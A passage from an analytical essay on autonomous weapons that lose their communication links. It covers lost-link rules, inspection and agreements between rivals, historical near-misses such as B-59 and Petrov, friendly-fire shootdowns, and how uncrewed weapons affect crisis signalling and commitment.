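The memorandum calls for faster adoption of AI but says that military AI must be robust and controllable. It defines robustness as maintaining performance in varied circumstances, and controllability as the ability to monitor a system and correct it when needed. Jamming puts these aims in conflict. A drone that keeps attacking without a link is robust, but nobody can monitor or correct it until the link returns. The memorandum does not say which aim takes priority. A new directive could settle this with a plain rule on lost links, like the one in the 2012 version.

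The Pentagon is also planning an Autonomous Warfare Command, which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced on 30 September. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that officials aim to nominate its commander by 7 January 2027 and have it working in an initial form by 1 October 2027. Vincent says Congress must authorise a new command of this kind, but National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* says the president can create one under existing law, although the special budget and purchasing powers Hegseth wants may need new legislation.

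The command could help or hinder efforts to set limits before launch. A single headquarters could give every service the same lost-link rules, and its staff would see more failures than any one unit does. But the mission statement Vincent quotes is about building uncrewed forces rapidly and cheaply. If the Pentagon judges the command by how many drones it fields and the cost of each target destroyed, a drone that returns when jammed will look like a poor investment.

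Limits can also fail without anyone repealing them. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes an October review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The auditors surveyed ten officials, each involved in a different military AI project. Four said their project's requirements did not align with the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment. The division that manages education on the principles had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February.

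Ten projects out of more than 300 are too few to give a reliable rate. Some were at an early stage, not all were weapons, and the principles come from a memo with less force than the directive. The answers about monitoring are still worrying. A software update could change how a drone behaves after losing its link, and its unit might not find out until the next time someone jammed the drone.

Britain has had a similar argument about how firm its limits should be. In 2022 the Ministry of Defence ruled out weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". In 2023 a House of Lords committee urged the government to adopt a working definition of autonomous weapons, partly because it is hard to make policy on something undefined, but the government declined. Its phrase, like the American "appropriate levels of human judgment", can justify either "return"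 or "search" depending on who decides what the context calls for. Because the wording is so flexible, a government can tighten its rules in a crisis without rewriting them, or loosen them in a war without telling anyone.

### Limits that a rival cannot inspect

If the northern state sets strict limits and keeps to them, it prevents some bad strikes whatever the south believes. But the limits can ease the south's fear of a surprise attack only if the south knows about them and trusts them.

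Published rules help somewhat, because a rival can learn from Directive 3000.09 that American autonomous weapons should have limits of time and area. But the rival cannot learn how large those limits are, whether the deputy secretary has signed a waiver, or what is in the classified annex that the June memorandum promised. The 2026 targeting doctrine is not public either. Just Security adds that some weapons can already operate fully autonomously and are semi-autonomous "by doctrine and policy alone", so a cautious rival will plan for full autonomy.

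Examining a weapon after an attack does not always show whether it acted autonomously. A 2021 United Nations report described the possible use of autonomous weapons in Libya, including the Kargu-2, a Turkish drone that reportedly attacked retreating forces without a data connection to an operator. Some analysts concluded that the drone was fully autonomous. The manufacturer disputes this and says an operator is meant to carry out its precision strikes.

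A rival could instead watch how the drones behave under jamming. If the south jams 30 northern drones and all of them turn back, it can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than one in ten drones of that kind would fail to turn back. This evidence is useful only while the drones' settings stay the same, and the north would be most likely to change them at the start of a war.

Physical limits are easier to trust than limits set in software. A drone with a ten-minute battery can't search for an hour. Examining a captured weapon can also show what its owner can't do with it, as it did with the V2Us that had no modems. Inspectors could check batteries, fuel tanks and radios much more easily than millions of lines of code. The owner could later fit larger batteries, but refitting a whole fleet takes longer than changing a setting and is harder to hide.

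Cryptography offers a partial check on software. Before a crisis, the north could deposit a digital fingerprint of its approved settings with a neutral body. After a disputed strike, it could reveal the settings, and the body could confirm that they matched the fingerprint. This would show that the north had not invented its limits afterwards, but it would not prove that the drone was running those settings. Proving that would require tamper-resistant hardware in the drone that both sides trusted, and the drone's explosion might destroy the evidence.

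Reassuring a rival also conflicts with denying it a sanctuary. The south will feel safer if it knows that northern drones turn back when jammed, but it will also know how to stop them. A government has to give up some military advantage to reassure its rival, and it gets little credit for restraint if it keeps its settings secret. The conflict is mildest for limits that an enemy can't easily exploit, such as a short expiry time. Knowing that a drone will stop hunting after 20 minutes helps the south much less than knowing that a jammer will send it home.

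### Agreements about behaviour

States can avoid part of the inspection problem by regulating conduct that both sides can see. The model is the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972 after years of collisions and mock attacks between their navies. It required captains to keep clear of each other's formations, banned simulated attacks in which crews aimed guns or missile launchers at the other side's ships, and set up regular meetings for naval officers to review what had gone wrong. It did not limit the number of ships or require inspections.

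Horowitz and Scharre proposed a similar agreement on autonomous incidents in 2021. In the border crisis, such an agreement might require armed drones to stay a certain distance from the line, move away from it when they lose their link, and avoid flying straight at the other side's positions. Each government would also name an officer the other could call about a stray drone. The south could check most of this with radar, without knowing anything about the software.

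The 1972 agreement did not end dangerous behaviour. In 1988 two Soviet warships deliberately bumped two American ones in the Black Sea. But both sides had officers who knew each other and a routine for dealing with complaints. An agreement on autonomous weapons would need more precise rules, because a captain can recognise an unusual situation and use common sense, whereas software can handle one only if someone foresaw it. Such an agreement would also do little once a war had begun, since armies at war will not agree to keep their drones away from each other. It is best suited to states at peace whose forces meet often, where a single unwanted strike would also matter most.

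The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy covers more ground, but it is not legally binding and has no inspection system. The United States launched it in 2023, and more than 50 states had endorsed it by the end of 2024, though Russia and China had not. Endorsing states promise sensible measures such as testing, training and the ability to deactivate a system that misbehaves. That last promise is hard to keep when a weapon is out of communication. The first version also called for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, its most direct answer to the fear of escalation, but the version that other states endorsed left this out. Horowitz values the declaration and the directive as models for countries still writing their own policies. That hope is reasonable among allies, but the declaration gives rivals little reason to trust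 each other's software.

### The Geneva talks

The broadest negotiations take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons likely to cause excessive injury or strike indiscriminately. States there first agreed to discuss autonomous weapons in 2013. The United Nations later set a 2026 target for a binding agreement, which states missed. Just Security attributes much of the slow progress to disagreement over definitions. In November 2026 the treaty's review conference gave government experts two years to draft an instrument but left open whether it would be legally binding. The talks require consensus, so a single state can delay or weaken the result.

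The experts have already discussed limits much like those in the conditional view. In their 2023 report, they said states should, when necessary, limit the types of target a weapon can attack and the duration, area and scale of its operation. If rivals adopted such limits, the danger from a "search" setting would fall in a crisis as well as in a war.

But the talks mainly concern the protection of civilians and soldiers under the laws of war. Escalation has received more attention elsewhere. In December 2023 the UN General Assembly voted 152 to 4 for a resolution expressing concern that these weapons could, among other things, start an arms race and lower the threshold for conflict. Russia voted against it. The resolution asked the secretary-general to gather states' views, but it set no rules for the weapons.

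An instrument that covered only the laws of war would leave out much of what could go wrong at the border. Those laws require that a target be military and that the expected harm to civilians not be excessive, but they do not address whether a strike will wreck a negotiation. To deal with escalation, the experts would have to add measures such as a default lost-link behaviour, expiry times, or a duty to warn the other side about a weapon that its owner can no longer recall. Without such measures, the northern drone could destroy the launcher nine minutes after the telephone call without harming civilians, leaving its permitted area or breaking any of the new rules.

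## Does hesitation by people near the weapon prevent wars?

Whether hesitation prevents wars depends on who hesitates and what that person can still stop. Rules loaded before launch cannot cover every situation, and a person near the weapon may notice something the rules do not cover and hold back. The standard examples are two Soviet officers. Vasily Arkhipov is credited with stopping a submarine captain from using a nuclear torpedo in 1962, and Stanislav Petrov judged a warning of American missiles to be false in 1983. But other people under similar pressure have shot down an airliner and their own side's aircraft.

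### Three people who can hold back

An operator looking at a particular target can hold back. A commander can refuse to launch a weapon, or reconsider after launching it. A political leader can withhold permission for an attack, call off one under way, or decline to retaliate for an enemy's attack.

| Who hesitates | What an autonomous weapon takes away | What survives when the link fails |
|---|---|---|
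| Operator | The choice of each target, and under jamming the chance to stop the attack | Nothing after launch |
| Launching commander | Under jamming, the power of recall | The decision to launch, and with what settings |
| Political leader | Under jamming, the power of recall | The decision to permit the attack, and the response to whatever follows |

With terminal guidance, the operator loses less of the chance to hesitate, having already chosen the target. The doubts that remain at higher levels of command are also less specific. An operator may doubt whether a particular lorry is military, while a commander choosing settings the day before can only worry about lorries in general.

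Losing the ability to recall a drone could make commanders and leaders more careful. A general who can't turn a drone around may wait until he is sure, rather than launch it early just to keep the option of attacking open. This helps only if he knows before launch that its link is likely to fail.

### Submarine B-59

On 1 October 1962, four Soviet diesel submarines left their Arctic base for Cuba, each carrying one nuclear torpedo. The US Navy hunted them during the Cuban missile crisis without knowing about the torpedoes. On 27 October, the submarine B-59 ran out of battery power and had to surface among American warships. Its captain, Valentin Savitsky, did not fire, and the submarine later escaped.

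Arkhipov was aboard as chief of staff of the submarine brigade. His 1997 talk, *Vice Admiral Vasili Arkhipov on Soviet Submarine Operations*, describes unreliable contact with headquarters and crews who followed the crisis through snatches of American public radio. They could tell that the situation was tense, but learned only after returning home that it had been on the verge of war.

To prevent a misunderstanding, Washington had told the Soviet foreign ministry that American ships would drop four or five harmless explosive charges to signal a submarine to surface. The submarine commanders say the message never reached them, according to the National Security Archive (2012), an American research organisation that publishes declassified documents. Peace News, a British campaign magazine, says the submarine B-59 did receive it.

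Witnesses disagree about how close Savitsky came to firing. Vadim Orlov, who led the radio-intercept team on board, says in the National Security Archive's *Recollections of Vadim Orlov (USSR Submarine B-59)* that the danger came while the submarine was submerged. The temperature in the compartments had reached 45 to 50 degrees, men were fainting, and charges were exploding beside the hull. After about four hours, Savitsky, who could not reach the General Staff, ordered the nuclear torpedo readied and shouted that the war might already have started. He then calmed down, consulted Arkhipov and the political officer, and decided to surface.

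The National Security Archive (2022) places the critical moment later, after the submarine had surfaced. American aircraft flew 20 to 30 metres above the conning tower, blinded the men on it with searchlights and fired cannon past the boat. Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another of the four submarines, said that Savitsky thought this was an attack, called for an urgent dive and ordered the nuclear torpedo prepared. A signals officer and his equipment were blocking the stairway. Arkhipov, still on the tower, saw that the Americans were signalling and called the captain back, and the order never reached the torpedo officer.

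Ketov was not there, and none of the crew members who support his account saw the exchange on the tower. Arkhipov saw it, but in his talk he did not mention a nuclear order or any part he played in stopping one. Both accounts could be true. Peace News, drawing on the historian Serhii Plokhy, reports that two other officers remembered one order to prepare the torpedo under water and another on the surface.

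In the popular version, three officers had to agree before firing, and Arkhipov alone refused. National Geographic's *You and Almost Everyone You Know Owe Your Life to This Man* (2016) gives this as the usual account but calls the details controversial. If the order never left the conning tower, there was no vote at that moment.

The orders are also uncertain. According to the Archive's 2012 account, the captains had oral instructions to use the nuclear torpedo if the Americans attacked and holed the hull. Arkhipov quoted written instructions that allowed the use of conventional weapons on an order from the navy's commander-in-chief or in response to an armed attack. He said that everything then depended on whether cannon fire from an aircraft counted as an armed attack.

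Software following these instructions might have behaved in different ways. A program that needed an order from headquarters would not have fired, since none came. One that fired when the hull was holed would probably not have fired either, provided its sensors could tell a breach from a leak. That would have been harder than it sounds, because Arkhipov described seals failing in the heat and water seeping into compartments. A program that fired in response to an armed attack might well have released the torpedo, given the more than 300 cannon shells.

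B-59 therefore does not clearly show that people are safer than machines. Savitsky was exhausted, furious and cut off. Software would have been cut off too, but not exhausted or furious. Savranskaya (2005), in *New sources on the role of Soviet submarines*, concluded that poor communications and failing equipment might have led Soviet commanders to contemplate using tactical nuclear weapons more than once. But in Ketov's account, Arkhipov recognised the lights as a message, which software could have done only if someone had prepared it to. The blocked stairway may have affected the outcome as much as either man did.

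### Petrov and the five missiles

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Petrov was commanding a bunker south of Moscow where officers checked warnings from a new satellite system. The computer reported a missile launch from the United States, then four more, and rated the alert's reliability as "highest". He telephoned army headquarters to report a malfunction. When nothing had landed twenty-three minutes later, he knew he had been right.

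In the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013), Petrov recalled that his orders were to rely on the computer. A separate team had seen no missiles, but its role was only to support his. He was also suspicious because the alert had passed 28 or 29 levels of checks so cleanly. Forden, Podvig and Postol write in *False alarm, nuclear danger* (2000) that he reasoned nobody starts a nuclear war with five missiles. They think high clouds over an American missile base reflected sunlight straight into the satellite's sensors.

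Some invented numbers can illustrate how much the small number of missiles reduced the chance that Petrov's alarm was real. Suppose the chance of a real attack on a given night was 1 in 10,000, and the chance of a false alarm was 1 in 1,000. An alarm would then mean a real attack about one time in 11. If only one real attack in 100 would begin with so few missiles, while false alarms usually show only a few, the chance falls to about 1 in 1,000. Petrov himself put the odds at 50-50, so he was probably weighing the consequences of each mistake as well as its likelihood.

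It is uncertain what Petrov prevented. The BBC says Soviet retaliation would have been almost certain if he had passed the warning on as real. But the computer may have sent the alarm up the chain of command automatically, and Forden and colleagues note that his later account suggests the General Staff were already calling him for more information. Several higher headquarters would also have assessed the alarm.

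Soviet forces were organised mainly to absorb a nuclear attack and then retaliate, so leaders would probably have waited for explosions on Soviet soil before launching. On a warning alone, they were likely to go no further than a preliminary command readying the forces to receive a launch order. Chatham House, the British foreign-policy institute, describes Petrov's call as heading off that possibility. This is more plausible than the claim that he personally stopped a nuclear war, and it does not diminish his judgement, since he could not know what his superiors would do.

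A program following Petrov's instructions would have confirmed the attack. If the rule had been to launch on satellite warning alone, this false alarm, caused by clouds, would have started a nuclear war. Also requiring ground radars to detect the warheads would have prevented a launch, but it would have cut the leaders' warning time from about 30 minutes to 15. Perimeter, the Soviet system described earlier, reportedly required a nuclear explosion before it would act, so it would not have reacted to the satellite warning.

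Petrov controlled no weapon. His job was to tell leaders what was happening, so he belonged to none of the three groups in the table. An army could fill its arsenal with autonomous drones and still keep officers like him, or replace those officers with software without owning any autonomous weapons.

### People who fired

In 1988 the crew of the *Vincennes* misread correct information from the ship's computer. An Iranian airliner was flying slowly and climbing in a civilian air corridor. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew*, the crew concluded that it was descending at the speed of a fighter, and the captain ordered two missiles fired when it was nine miles away. The investigators pointed to stress from a clash with Iranian patrol boats and to "task fixation and unconscious distortion of data".

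A rule against firing at climbing aircraft in civilian corridors would have saved all 290 people, but an attacker who learned of the rule could climb along the corridor too. Still, the shootdown is the clearest case against the idea that a person under pressure will necessarily be more cautious than software.

The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 are a closer match for the weapons at issue, because automation, poor communications and human trust all played a part. The battery that destroyed the British Tornado on 22 March was still waiting for its communications equipment to arrive from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery and knew little about the aircraft around them. The UK Ministry of Defence's summary of the accident inquiry says that a fuller picture would probably have helped them identify the jet as friendly. It lists the battery's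 "autonomous operation", which here means that the crew were working largely alone, as a contributory factor.

The Tornado's identification equipment had also failed. Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that the battery was following its self-defence rules when it mistook the jet for a missile that homes in on radars. The battery's crew therefore believed they were its target.

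Commanders then put the launchers on standby to give crews time to hesitate, but a battery still shot down the American F-18 on 2 April. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), an army psychologist who worked with the Patriot for more than 35 years, traces this to an order from battalion headquarters, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley writes that the officer who gave the order wanted only to prepare to fire. The battery was in automatic mode, however, so it launched an interceptor, which hit the jet because there was no real missile to hit.

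The crew could still have aborted the interceptor in flight. An army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not ending the engagement, but Hawley thinks this was unfair because the crew had done what they were trained to do. A commander had wanted a pause and the interceptor could be recalled, but neither saved the pilot because nobody realised in time what the battery was doing.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory body, found that the Patriot's procedures were largely automatic and that crews had learned to trust the software. That approach suits a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq there were about 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile the batteries engaged. If the software misidentified even one friendly flight in 1,000 as a missile, a hypothetical rate, it would produce four false alarms for each real one, and a crew that believed every alarm would be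 wrong 80 per cent of the time.

The board recommended giving operators more control. An army briefing, reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), went further and urged crews to run the system manually. Hawley doubts that putting a person at the console is enough, because people are bad at watching a machine for hours and then stepping in within seconds. He calls an automated system with a badly trained crew "a de facto fully automated system". He still considers a high level of automation necessary against many missiles at once, and the Patriot did well at that task, making eight interceptions and probably a ninth.

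Armed forces also give their people mixed incentives to hold back. Petrov was reprimanded for mistakes in his logbook. The Pentagon withdrew an administrative censure when it approved the US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988). American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reported that American investigators found no negligence by the crew that shot down the Tornado, and nobody was disciplined. An operator could reasonably conclude that following the procedure is safer for their career than questioning it.

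### Authority given in advance

Long before there were drones that could be jammed, nuclear planners faced the same problem of losing contact with whoever gives the orders. An enemy might kill the president or cut his communications before he could order retaliation. In the late 1950s President Eisenhower authorised certain senior commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons if an attack left no time or no means to reach him. Strategists call this pre-delegation. It makes an attack on the leadership less attractive, but it also means more people can start a nuclear war by mistake. If the accounts are right, the oral instructions to the Soviet submarine captains were an informal version of pre-delegation.

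Britain has an arrangement that looks much like a lost-link setting. Each new prime minister writes a letter to the commanders of the country's missile submarines, to be opened only if an attack has destroyed the government. The prime minister decides in calm conditions and can't revise the decision afterwards. But unlike a drone, the submarine has officers aboard who must judge whether the government has really gone and who could refuse to carry out the letter.

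The political scientist Peter Feaver called the underlying difficulty the "always/never" dilemma. Leaders want a weapon that always works when they order its use and never works otherwise, but most measures that help with one aim harm the other.

Suppose a weapon fires when it receives one signal. The signal gets through 95 per cent of the time when a leader sends it, and appears by error in 1 per cent of the crises in which no leader sends it. Engineers could instead use two independent signals and have the weapon fire only if it receives both, or if it receives either one.

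| Design | Fires when ordered | Fires when nobody ordered it |
|---|---|---|
| One signal | 95% | 1% |
| Two signals, both needed | 90.25% | 0.01% |
| Two signals, either enough | 99.75% | 1.99% |

Jamming makes the choice harder because it blocks genuine orders without necessarily reducing false ones. Designers of jam-resistant weapons solve the problem of blocked orders by removing the need for a signal after launch. A government might reasonably accept some risk of error with a drone that can destroy one lorry, at least once a war is under way, but the same risk would be absurd with a nuclear torpedo.

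### How much the near-misses prove

People tell the stories of B-59 and Petrov because somebody held back. If Savitsky had fired, historians would discuss him among the causes of a war. Nobody has a full list of the crises in which an officer might have hesitated, so we can't work out from the famous successes how often hesitation prevents war.

Secrecy distorts the record in the opposite direction by hiding cases of restraint, which leave almost no evidence unless someone talks. A wrongful shot leaves wreckage and usually leads to an inquiry. The submarine commanders tried to suppress the B-59 story for almost 40 years, and Petrov kept silent for ten. There may be many more cases of restraint that never became public.

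Two cases would be too few to draw a conclusion from, even if they were a fair sample. If people held back in only one such crisis in four, they would still hold back twice in a row about 6 per cent of the time. It is also unclear whether either man was the last barrier to war. Petrov almost certainly wasn't, and if a nuclear torpedo had been fired at American ships, Kennedy would still have had to decide how to respond, although under terrible pressure.

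Most weapons built for jamming carry conventional warheads, and in conventional incidents the restraint that matters most has often come later, from more senior people. On the same day as the B-59 incident, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American U-2 spy plane without Moscow's approval, killing its pilot. It was Kennedy who held back, putting off the retaliatory strike on the missile site that his advisers had expected.

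A similar incident occurred in September 2022, when a Russian fighter fired a missile near a British surveillance aircraft over the Black Sea. A news report reposted by the National Security Archive (2022) mentions it alongside B-59. Moscow blamed a technical malfunction, but Western officials later said that the pilot had taken an ambiguous instruction as permission to fire, and that a second pilot had objected. The missile missed, and neither government escalated.

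Leaders can still show restraint when a weapon is autonomous, but no one near it can object, as the second pilot did, or recognize a signal at a glance, as Arkhipov did. On this evidence, removing the people near a conventional weapon would probably create more incidents for leaders to contain, but the link to war is much weaker. Removing them from a nuclear weapon would be far more serious, because a single mistake could leave leaders little room to contain the consequences.

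Ordinary records of drone attacks would be better evidence than famous near-misses. Piloted drones send back video, so an army that kept the recordings could count how often operators broke off an attack and how often they were right to do so. No army is known to have published such a count. Even with one, researchers would still have to estimate how many of the mistaken strikes avoided would have widened a war.

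## Can weapons that cannot be reached send or read signals?

The searchlights that American aircraft shone on B-59 were a signal, and in Ketov's account they worked only because a man on the tower recognised them as one. Governments in a crisis depend on such exchanges. Neither side can see what the other intends, and each has reason to exaggerate its resolve, so both watch what the other's forces do. A weapon that has lost its link can still act in ways that a rival takes for a signal, but its owner can no longer choose those actions, and the weapon's software may not recognise the reply.

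### What makes a signal believable

Governments signal by sending messages, moving forces, firing warning shots and visibly holding back, for instance by keeping a fleet in port. People often misread or miss these signals. In June 2021 Russia said that its forces had fired warning shots and dropped bombs in the path of HMS *Defender*, a British destroyer sailing near Crimea. Britain denied that anyone had fired warning shots at the ship and said it believed the Russians were holding a gunnery exercise. The Long Term Strategy Group (2014), an American consultancy, saw a similar failure when human players simulated a war in East Asia. The Chinese side moved its ballistic missile submarines into the Bohai Sea to show resolve, but the American side received no intelligence about the move.

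A signal that arrives may still not be believed, because a government that would never fight can make the same threats as one that would. In 1997, the political scientist James Fearon distinguished two ways around this problem. A government can sink costs, which means paying for something now, such as a troop deployment overseas, whether or not a fight follows. Or it can tie its hands, which means arranging to suffer later if it fails to act, for instance by making a public promise that would be humiliating to break.

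Suppose that keeping a disputed island is worth 60 to a government that would fight for it and 20 to one that would not. If sending a fleet costs 30, the government that would not fight loses 10 by sending it, even if the rival backs down. Only the determined government sends the fleet, so the rival can believe the signal. A public promise costs nothing if it works. Suppose that breaking it costs 30, and let q be the chance that the rival ignores the promise. A government that would not fight can gain by bluffing if

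20 × (1 − q) > 30 × q, or q < 0.4

The promise therefore separates the determined from the bluffers only if rivals test promises fairly often. Fearon found that leaders do better on average by tying their hands than by sinking costs, but that tying their hands creates a greater risk of war.

Troops stationed abroad, like the West Berlin garrison, cost money now, and their deaths would draw their government into a war. Schelling called such a force a tripwire. Sacks also cites Glenn Snyder, another strategist of the period, who compared the troops to a plate-glass window that an attacker has to break.

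Placing uncrewed weapons in harm's way shows little resolve compared with placing troops there, because the weapons are often cheap and nobody aboard can die. But they may be better than troops at committing a government to act, since a weapon that fires automatically can bind the government more firmly than any promise.

### A frigate, a reef and a lost link

Suppose a mainland state and an island state both claim a reef. The mainland state has stationed an armed uncrewed vessel there and programmed it to fire on any foreign warship that comes within five nautical miles of the reef. The island state sends a frigate with 150 people aboard to escort a supply boat. The frigate is ten nautical miles from the reef and sailing toward it at 15 knots when the uncrewed vessel loses contact with its operators. The frigate will reach the five-mile limit in 20 minutes.

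Soon afterwards the vessel turns towards the frigate and switches on the radar that aims its missiles. If the vessel had a crew, the frigate's captain could assume that another captain had chosen to do this, probably with approval from ashore. Without a crew on board, he can't tell whether a minister ordered the move just before the link failed, the software is following a rule that someone loaded last month, or a sensor is faulty. His government calls the mainland government, which denies giving the order, as it would even if it had given it.

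An example with invented numbers shows how much less the island government can learn from the move when the vessel is uncrewed. Suppose it thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that its rival wants a fight. A rival that wanted one would make this move nine times in ten with either kind of vessel. A rival that did not would make it one time in ten with a crewed ship, but perhaps five times in ten with an uncrewed vessel following a preset rule. The island government should then raise its estimate to 69 per cent if a crewed ship makes the move, but only to 31 per cent if an uncrewed vessel does.

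This could calm the crisis, because the island government has less reason to assume the worst, but only if it knows the link is down. If it believes operators ashore are steering the vessel, it will react as it would to a crewed ship. Uncertainty about the link also gives an aggressive government an excuse. *Deterrence in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, an academic article mainly about nuclear weapons, warns that states could use autonomous drones for small probing attacks that wear down a rival's resolve without provoking retaliation. *U.S. Military Investments in Autonomy and AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, raises a related worry about navies using autonomous surface vessels to deceive an enemy. A captain who has met decoys before may dismiss a real warning.

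With 12 minutes left, the frigate's captain fires a shot into the water ahead of the vessel. A human crew would probably understand that he missed on purpose to warn them away. Software has to fit the splash into a category its developers prepared, and an attack on the vessel is an obvious candidate. In his essay for RAND, Laird feared that autonomous weapons would mistake a show of resolve for preparations for an imminent attack. If the vessel's rules let it shoot back, the warning shot could start a fight.

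Suppose the vessel does nothing, and the captain then slows down, points his guns away and switches off his targeting radar. A sailor would see this as an offer to de-escalate. Software that checks only the type of ship and its distance from the reef would detect only that a warship is still approaching, slightly more slowly than before.

Engineers could program some of these signals into the software. In 2014 the navies of 21 countries around the Pacific adopted the Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea, a voluntary set of signals and radio phrases that also advises captains not to aim guns or targeting radars at other ships. An uncrewed vessel could be programmed with the code, and its cameras might recognise flashing lights even when jamming blocks the radio. But if a certain pattern of lights makes the vessel hold its fire, a hostile frigate can flash that pattern and keep approaching.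 The two governments could agree on a secret signal instead, but they would have to do so before a crisis, when they may not see the need.

Five minutes before the frigate reaches the line, the two governments agree by telephone that the frigate will turn back and the uncrewed vessel will withdraw. The frigate gets its order at once and turns away a mile and a quarter short of the line. The vessel gets no order and stays where it is with its radar on, so the mainland state appears to have broken its half of the deal within minutes.

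The mainland state could not have honored a deal that let the frigate deliver supplies just once, because it could not have stopped its own vessel from firing. It could offer only terms that fit the rule already loaded on the vessel, so in practice the other side had to make the concession. Governments usually find it easier to back down when both give something up.

The mainland government could still reduce the danger by explaining exactly what the vessel will do, but its ministers would have to know this themselves. Leys points out that civilian policymakers and military commanders may disagree about what autonomous weapons can do, because people define these weapons in different ways. A minister who wrongly promises that the vessel will ignore supply boats could do more harm than one who admits to not knowing.

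The same problem could prolong a war. CNAS (2021) warns that wars may be harder to end if combat becomes too fast for people and they hand control to machines. But Horowitz and colleagues suggest that automation could make military communications more resilient. That would leave fewer weapons out of contact.

### An automatic response as a commitment

If the island government had known from the start that nobody could stop the vessel from firing, it might never have sent the frigate. A threat to sink a warship over a reef is hard to believe when a government must give the order, because the order could start a war. In the game of chicken, two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. The strategist Herman Kahn described a driver who throws his steering wheel out of the window, so only the other driver can swerve. The owner of a weapon that cannot be reached is in a similar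 position to the driver without a wheel, because the owner can no longer stop the weapon from firing.

The other driver has to see the wheel go out of the window. Suppose the island government gains 10 if its frigate reaches the reef unharmed and loses 90 if the vessel fires. If b is the chance of being fired on, as the island government sees it, the frigate should turn back when

90 × b > 10 × (1 − b), or b > 0.1

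Suppose also that a crewed ship would fire on 5 per cent of intruders, and that the island government knows this. The government would send the frigate every time, and five encounters in 100 would end in shooting. An uncrewed vessel that always fires would deter the frigate whenever the government knew and believed that rule. Otherwise, the frigate would sail on and the vessel would fire. The uncrewed vessel would therefore cause fewer clashes than the crewed ship only if the government knew and believed the rule in more than 95 encounters out of 100.

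These figures are invented, and a crewed ship that fired more often would make the automatic weapon look better. But they also show why a government might choose automation even when it makes fighting more likely. The crewed ship lets the frigate through 95 times in 100. If the mainland state cares enough about the reef, it may accept more clashes to keep the frigate out.

Sacks examines the same problem with his uncrewed blockade. He considers whether the weapons act as their owner expects and whether the owner has convinced the rival that they will.

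| Sacks's name for the case | Do the weapons follow their rule reliably? | Is the rival convinced? | What can happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tripwire deterrence | Yes | Yes | Both sides know where the line is, so this case is the most stable |
| Tripwire bluff | No | Yes | The rival discovers the weakness and calls the bluff |
| Single-side uncertainty | Yes | No | The rival has to guess, and may sail into a real threat |
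| Brinkmanship deterrence | No | No | Neither side knows what the weapons will do |

Sacks recommends testing such weapons openly, so that their owner learns whether they work and the rival sees the result. A navy could invite foreign officers to watch a vessel sink target barges that cross a line and spare those that stop short. The demonstration would reveal information about the weapon's sensors and range, so Sacks expects governments to be tempted by secrecy.

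A peacetime demonstration also does not prove that the vessel at the reef is in automatic mode today. The mainland state could announce that it is while secretly keeping an operator in charge. The island state could test the claim by sending a cheap uncrewed boat across the line. If the vessel destroys the boat, the island state learns the rule without losing a sailor. If the vessel holds its fire, the island state may conclude that the threat is empty and send the frigate next. That conclusion could be badly wrong, because the software may ignore small boats and fire only on warships.

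A rule works only on people who can choose to obey it, even if everyone believes it. If the frigate's engines fail and the current carries it over the line, its captain can't obey. A mainland captain could see that he was in trouble, but the autonomous vessel would fire unless its developers had planned for drifting ships.

A threat must also include a promise of safety. "Come closer and I will shoot" gives the frigate no reason to stop unless stopping keeps it safe. An automatic weapon can make this promise convincing, because software with a fixed rule about distance does not act out of anger. Savitsky, the captain of B-59, was much harder to predict. The argument is strong for a rule that depends only on distance, but weaker for software that has to decide whether a ship is a warship or whether its behaviour is hostile. Sacks notes that engineers struggle to predict what neural networks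 will do in a specific situation, since the networks give little insight into how they reach a result. If jamming has also disrupted satellite navigation, the vessel may be wrong about where the five-mile line is.

Sacks cites a 2013 study from China's Academy of Military Science, which argued that new military concepts strengthen deterrence when they make an enemy less certain. Uncertainty might discourage a government that is planning an attack months ahead, but it is less helpful to a captain who has 20 minutes to work out how to avoid being shot at.

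### What RAND's wargame found

RAND explored several of these ideas in a wargame for *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), a study by Yuna Huh Wong and eight colleagues, including Laird. Wong described the scenario in *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), a RAND interview. It is set in a future where China is the dominant power in its region and the United States, Japan and South Korea are trying to balance against it. All of them have AI and autonomous systems. The researchers wanted to know whether a conflict would escalate at machine speed if machines made decisions at machine speed.

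They had wondered beforehand whether the machines might destroy one another while nobody cared, but the fighting escalated until people died. Wong recalled that the first deaths "really raised the temperature" and that it was a different game afterwards. She also said the machines escalated in ways people did not expect and could not manage.

During the conflict, players put their systems on different autonomous settings to signal resolve and commitment. They were tying their hands, as the mainland state does at the reef. RAND also found that the speed of the autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation. It lists these as separate findings, so they don't show that the signals caused the escalation. Still, both happened in the same game, and a setting that a player chooses to look determined also leaves people less time to intervene.

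RAND's other two findings from the game were that crewed forces may be better for deterrence and that replacing them with uncrewed forces may not look like a weaker commitment. The first fits the idea of a tripwire, because a rival that attacks crewed forces has to kill someone. The two findings seem to conflict, but both could be true if rivals and allies judge differently. A rival may care most about whether an attack would kill Americans, while an ally may care more about whether the United States has kept enough weapons nearby to defend it. If so, a government could replace ships' crews with software without alarming its allies, but its rival could still take more risks.

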